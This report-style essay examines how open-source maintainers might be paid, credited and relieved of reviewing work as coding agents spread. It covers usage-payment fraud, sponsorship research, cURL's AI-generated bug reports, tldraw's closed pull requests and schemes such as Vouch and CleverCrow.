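The results are reassuring about people faking popularity to attract users, but less so about payment by usage. Someone who is paid for each download does not need to attract users. The fake downloads only have to be counted, and in the experiment they were. At a tenth of a cent each, the 481,400 downloads would have earned about $481, and running the script for longer could have earned far more.

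The researchers kept the number of fake stars and downloads small for ethical reasons, so a larger campaign might still attract users. They also studied people's choices, and they note that agents may install packages with much less scrutiny. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with coding agents.

One attempt to reward maintainers has already attracted large-scale fraud. Tea.xyz was designed to pay open-source developers in cryptocurrency according to measures of their packages' importance. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that by November 2025 researchers had found more than 150,000 junk packages on npm linked to the scheme. Sonatype had found about 15,000 in April 2024. Automated tools published the packages, which depended on one another in circles. If A depends on B, B on C and C on A, each appears to have a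 user, although no real program needs any of them.

Counting what agents install for paying customers would make this fraud harder. A circle of junk packages would earn nothing unless an agent someone had paid for installed one of them. If an AI company pooled 1% of each $20 monthly subscription, a fraudster would have to generate as much counted usage as 100 average subscribers to recover the $20. An agent that worked around the clock might manage that, unless the company divided each subscriber's money only among the projects that subscriber used. Stolen accounts would make the fraud cheaper.

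A maintainer could still make a popular package depend on junk packages, and real users' agents would then install them. Payment data would not reveal this, so someone would have to review the code.

### Credit without payment

An AI company could credit projects without paying them, by telling users whose work they are relying on. Errors in credit would matter less than errors in payments, and there would be less reason to cheat.

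Most open-source licences already require some credit, but many people don't give it. The MIT licence, for example, lets people copy code if they keep its copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced notices from datasets to AI models and from models to applications, and found that they often disappeared, especially when developers built a model into an application. The audit did not cover ordinary packages, where installers usually keep the licence file. Even when the notice survives, few users open the folder it is in.

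These rules may not apply when AI rewrites a program. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python package that detects how a text file is encoded, rewrote it with Claude and replaced its LGPL licence with the less demanding MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that the rewrite was not independent of his code. Bleasel reports that two open-source lawyers see little basis for keeping the old licence, but no court has ruled on the case.

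A list of packages at the end of each session would be more visible. Lulla and Zhang also plan to test whether agents disclose new packages completely and accurately when told to. An AI company could avoid relying on the model for this list by having ordinary software generate it from the lockfile, but the list for a large program might contain a thousand names.

Agents sometimes name projects without being asked. In Amplifying's test, Fable 5 wrote its own code 163 times, and in 53 of those cases it named a product that could later replace that code. All 16 caches it wrote came with a note recommending Redis if the program grew. Such a note may lead someone to use Redis, but readers can't tell from it whose code the model learned from.

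Funding links could turn credit into donations. Software can read the funding addresses on npm and those that GitHub projects list in a file called FUNDING.yml. skills.sh's *Sponsor Finder* (2026) describes an add-on for coding agents that reads both. When a user types "/sponsor" and the name of a project, the agent looks up the project's direct and indirect dependencies, finds their funding links, checks that the links work and groups the packages by maintainer. The add-on has about 8,700 installations.

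A maintainer who posts on the programmers' site DEV Community as attribution.md proposes that projects include a short file asking agents to tell users when they have used the project's code and to suggest giving it a star on GitHub. The user would decide whether to give the star. The proposal counts code that an agent reads from a particular project, but not general patterns that the model learned in training. One programmer replied that an agent can use 30 packages in a session and that nobody wants 30 prompts. The maintainer suggested a single message listing about five projects.

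No agent supported the file when its author announced it, and no major AI company is known to have adopted it by December 2026. The closest thing to adoption is Sponsor Finder, an add-on in GitHub's public collection for its Copilot assistant. But it runs only when a user asks for it, so it mainly helps people who already want to sponsor someone.

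## Whether money can replace recognition and reviewing time

If an AI company paid for every package its agents used, maintainers would still miss the people who used to write to them. Koren's question of why anyone should write software "only used by machines" would remain. Maintainers also have more to check, because people use agents to produce code changes and bug reports.

### Why people contribute

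Most contributors do not work mainly for money. In the survey behind *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), fewer than a third of respondents gave pay as a reason for contributing. Fun, learning, sharing knowledge and a belief that code should be open were still important, as in earlier surveys. Pay matters a little more to people who stay, with 12.4% mentioning it as a reason for starting and 16.6% as a reason for continuing. The share who mentioned fun doubled, from 9.2% to 18.9%, and more people mentioned reputation too. Maintainers have usually stayed for years, so they may care more about both pay and recognition than the average contributor.

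cURL offers a partial answer to Koren's question. It ran unseen inside phones, cars and televisions long before coding agents existed, yet Stenberg wrote on its thirtieth anniversary, in November 2026, that he is still eager to start work every morning. He added that little changes for the developers when a project grows from a thousand installations to billions, because they still work with similar people in similar ways. A maintainer may therefore need only a small group of interested people, however many machines use the software. But Stenberg has also won gold medals and spoken to hundreds of audiences, which the author of an obscure package can't expect.

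### What happens when sponsors pay

*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 100,000 GitHub users before and after GitHub Sponsors opened in 2019. It compared people who signed up to receive money with randomly chosen users who did not. After the launch, the number of projects started, issues reported and commits made by those who signed up each rose by over 50% relative to the other group, although many of them had not received any money.

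The researchers found that after the first payment, recipients started fewer new projects and did less community work, such as reporting issues, but wrote code as often as before. The amount they received made no detectable difference. GitHub had matched donations up to $5,000 in a developer's first year, so income roughly halved when the matching ended, but activity did not measurably change.

Conti and colleagues suspect "crowding out", in which a reward weakens a person's own wish to do the work. But recipients may instead have concentrated on the project their sponsors were paying for, which is what a funder of upkeep would want.

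Two other studies found that money does more for routine work than for new ideas or conversation. *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, by Medappa and Tunc, found that sponsorship increased maintenance but left the creation of new software largely unchanged, except among the people most involved in the community, who created less. Sponsored developers asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, but edited and reviewed other people's posts as much as before. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found a short-lived rise in commits after sponsorship and a slight negative effect over a longer period.

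These results support paying maintainers for upkeep more than paying them to start new projects. They don't refute the economists' model, though, because it assumes that developers respond to the reward they expect before they start. The rise in activity among people who had only signed up fits that assumption. A revenue-sharing scheme open to every package could encourage newcomers even if recipients later started fewer projects.

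None of these studies tests what a living wage would do. GitHub Sponsors pays its participants an average of about $340 a year, too little for anyone to give up a job. Stenberg worked on cURL as a hobby for 23 years and has worked on it full time since 2019, with income from companies that buy support. He still spends his late evenings on it for pleasure, so in his case a salary gave him more time for the work without taking away his enjoyment of it.

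A sponsorship can also be a form of recognition. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that many sponsors are active developers themselves, so the money often comes from a peer who knows the work. An automatic payment from an AI company would not express a peer's appreciation, so the same sum might motivate a maintainer less.

### cURL after its bug bounty

cURL began paying outsiders for finding security flaws in April 2019, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. AI tools later made it easy to write long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Geerling puts the fall in the share of useful reports at 15% to 5%. cURL ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed the "too strong incentives" that a bounty gives people to make up problems.

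The invented flaws soon disappeared, but the workload grew. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty probably did little to improve the quality. When asked what cURL had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

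Accurate reports can take more time than false ones. Stenberg has to confirm a real flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning. In May, he wrote that cURL was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that handling them took up almost all his days. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

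The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg described feeling immediate relief, and the maintainers again had time for new features and for changes that had been waiting for review. They had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break, which might have led worried companies to buy support contracts, but no new company did.

The relief did not last. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity. Since 26 October, cURL has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. Stenberg called this a step in a "survival strategy" for maintainers close to their limit. By late 2026, cURL had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

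### tldraw without outside code

At tldraw, the trouble came from pull requests. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes some that passed every test but ignored how the rest of the program worked. Many contributors never came back to finish theirs. Some pull requests tried to fix faults that did not exist, and Ruiz found that he had caused these himself by using an AI script that turned his hasty notes into tidy issue reports and sometimes invented faults. Strangers then had their own agents write fixes. Nobody would have put that much effort into his old notes, which were obviously rough.

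In January 2026 Ruiz announced that tldraw would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He writes code with AI, expects his team to do the same, and did not object to AI-written code as such. He put the value of outside code at "probably less than zero", arguing that writing code had become the easy part, while judging whether a change made sense still required knowledge of the project.

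tldraw has not reopened. tldraw's *Contributing* page still turns away outside code but invites bug reports, feature requests and links to example code. The company can afford this more easily than a volunteer project can, because it has its own programmers. It also calls its code "source available" rather than open source.

Other projects have restricted access too. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* lists several, including the browser engine Ladybird, which stopped taking public pull requests in June. In February, GitHub added settings that let any project limit or turn off pull requests. Projects' reasons vary, and Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) mainly cites attacks in which criminals slip harmful code into widely used software.

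### Payment without extra hours

Usage-based payments depend on how often agents install a package, so they can be far out of proportion to the maintainer's workload, which depends on how many people send reports and changes. For example, a scheme that counted declared dependencies would pay Stenberg almost nothing, although he receives a report every day.

Even a generous payment does not by itself reduce the reviewing work. A maintainer who receives 30 reports a month and needs three hours for each has 90 hours of work, whether the payment is $50 or $5,000 a month. The larger sum helps only if the maintainer can use it to give up other paid work or hire someone.

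A bounty can add to the review queue because it pays the reporter and leaves the project to check the report. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real flaw, and an AI tool can write a report for $2. If one report in 20 (5%) is genuine, the reporter gains an average of $23 per report. If a maintainer spends two hours on every report, the project spends 40 hours for each real flaw, compared with about 13 hours if 15% of reports are genuine.

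Bounties can also change what maintainers do. In 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security platform HackerOne began to pay outsiders who found flaws in Python. Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, compared Python's maintainers, who did not claim the rewards, with Java's from 2012 to 2019. After the bounty began, Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs and proposed fewer improvements. Total proposals and the related code also declined, although the bounty improved security. The researchers ruled out an overload of reports as the cause. They think it more likely that maintainers had learned from hunting for bugs and learned less when outsiders did more of the hunting.

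Recognition can attract poor work just as money can. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told Learner that many people send in low-effort changes to put "Python contributor" on their CVs. People did this before AI, for example by running a spellchecker over the documentation. A scheme that gave contributors more public credit, or a share of a project's usage payments, could therefore leave maintainers with more low-effort changes to review.

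### Paying reviewers and giving them AI tools

Money can still buy reviewing time if projects use it to pay more people. Stenberg wants companies that use cURL to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers and spread the work. Reviewing is also the kind of routine task that sponsorship seems to encourage. But the sums on offer are small. In June, Stenberg thanked two new sponsors for $1,000 a month each. Together they give $24,000 a year, about 40% of the $58,700 in the paper's main example.

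New reviewers also take time to train. Godot (2026), a project that makes free software for building games, calls reviewing its largest bottleneck and says few people are qualified to do it. Suppose an experienced reviewer who normally handles 20 changes a week handles only 15 for six months while teaching a newcomer, who reviews nothing during that time. The project falls 130 changes behind, so a grant that ended at that point would have made the backlog worse. If the newcomer then handles 15 changes a week, the project needs about nine more weeks to catch up.

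AI companies can give maintainers free subscriptions and credits more easily than they can provide reviewers. cURL's maintainers use AI tools to check proposed changes, and Stenberg thinks they would accept worse code without these tools. He writes that the tools "help us, they don't replace us", since people still review every change. AI scans of the existing code led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year.

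Those fixes take work, however. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent cURL 45 vulnerability reports in a single email, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards and suggested a change that would have created a vulnerability. Some of the suggested fixes were nearly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. No user had ever run into most of the bugs, and Stenberg may withdraw from the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

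Free tools probably help most when the maintainer decides what the agent works on. Balter revived his WordPress plugin that way, and his project gets few messages from strangers. cURL, by contrast, receives findings from hundreds of other people who have the same tools.

### Vouching for contributors

Maintainers can also save time by reading fewer contributions. In February, Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that requires people to be explicitly vouched for before they can take part in a project, according to Nesbitt in *OSS Is Going Just Great*. Projects can use it to judge the person before anyone spends time on the code, which is useful now that poor code looks much like good code.

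Vouching suits code changes much better than security reports. A maintainer who closes a stranger's pull request unread deprives users of at most an improvement, but ignoring a stranger's report of a real flaw leaves users exposed to attack. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most of cURL's reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before. A rule that admitted only known people would therefore reject most reports. cURL also can't simply dismiss minor flaws, because if it refuses to register a true vulnerability, someone can appeal and have another body register it. Vouch could keep out many of the pull requests that troubled tldraw, but few of the security reports that are wearing out cURL's maintainers.

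It also favours people who already know someone. Godot's rules are gentler. Anyone with three or fewer accepted changes needs permission before adding a feature, but can start with bug fixes and documentation. The note-taking app Joplin went further and closes newcomers' changes without review, under a policy titled *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. One person who had contributed for a year had to ask whether the ban applied to them.

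### Users fund an agent that the maintainer directs

CleverCrow lets the maintainer approve a coding agent's plan before it writes any code, whereas usually a stranger runs the agent and the maintainer has to deal with the result. According to CleverCrow's *Community-funded coding agents for maintainers*, users pledge a few dollars towards an issue they want fixed. If the maintainer chooses to take it on, an agent drafts a plan, which the maintainer corrects or approves. The agent then writes the code and submits it as a draft, which the maintainer can send back up to five times. Users pay for the computing plus a 20% fee and get back whatever is left of their pledges.

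This addresses two of Ruiz's complaints, because someone who knows the project decides whether the issue makes sense and the maintainer receives no unrequested code. A pledge is also mild evidence that the issue affects a real person, which many of the faults that AI scans find do not.

But CleverCrow pays only for computing, which has become cheap. In the website's example, a user pledges $5 and the job costs 34 cents. If the maintainer spends half an hour reviewing the plan and the code, that time is worth $25 at $50 an hour, but the maintainer receives none of the money. CleverCrow tells users that they are buying "compute and maintainer attention", although only the computing has a price. A reviewing fee set by the maintainer would fix this, but at $25 a job many users might no longer pledge. The service also does nothing about security reports, which arrive whether or not anyone has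 funded them.

### Where new maintainers would come from

Projects have traditionally found maintainers among their contributors. Stenberg came to cURL this way. In 1996 he found a program of little more than 100 lines by Rafael Sagula and emailed him corrections. Sagula was not keen to deal with them, so Stenberg took over the program, which became cURL. Ruiz tells a similar story about the drawing tool Excalidraw. Its maintainers closed his first attempt to add new arrowheads and told him to discuss the idea first. He worked through several designs with them and had learned the project's history by the time they accepted his code.

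An agent can now produce the arrowheads without its user learning any of this. Godot's maintainers find reviewing tedious but worthwhile when it teaches someone who may later join them, and "demoralizing" when their advice goes to a machine. In a January 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, listed in Nesbitt's timeline, developers who used AI learned less and were worse at finding faults. If this holds for open-source contributors, a project could run out of people who understand its code even while accepting more code than ever.

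Some projects still attract newcomers. Of the 43 people who wrote code for cURL's late-summer release, 29 were new to the project. Those figures don't measure how many will stay, and cURL is far better known than most packages. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, has no successor in mind and opposes naming one. He relies on thorough documentation, which he expects would let others carry on without him.

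Funders who want projects to outlast their present maintainers would have to pay for teaching as well as upkeep. At $58,700 a year each, paying a trainee for six months and an experienced maintainer for a quarter of their time over the same period would cost about $37,000. The Open Source Pledge's recent yearly payments could train about 90 people this way if its members funded nothing else, and those people would then need an income to stay. Before writing any code, trainees could report problems and discuss designs, which Ruiz still wants outsiders to do, or use cURL's public reports to practise judging whether a flaw is real.
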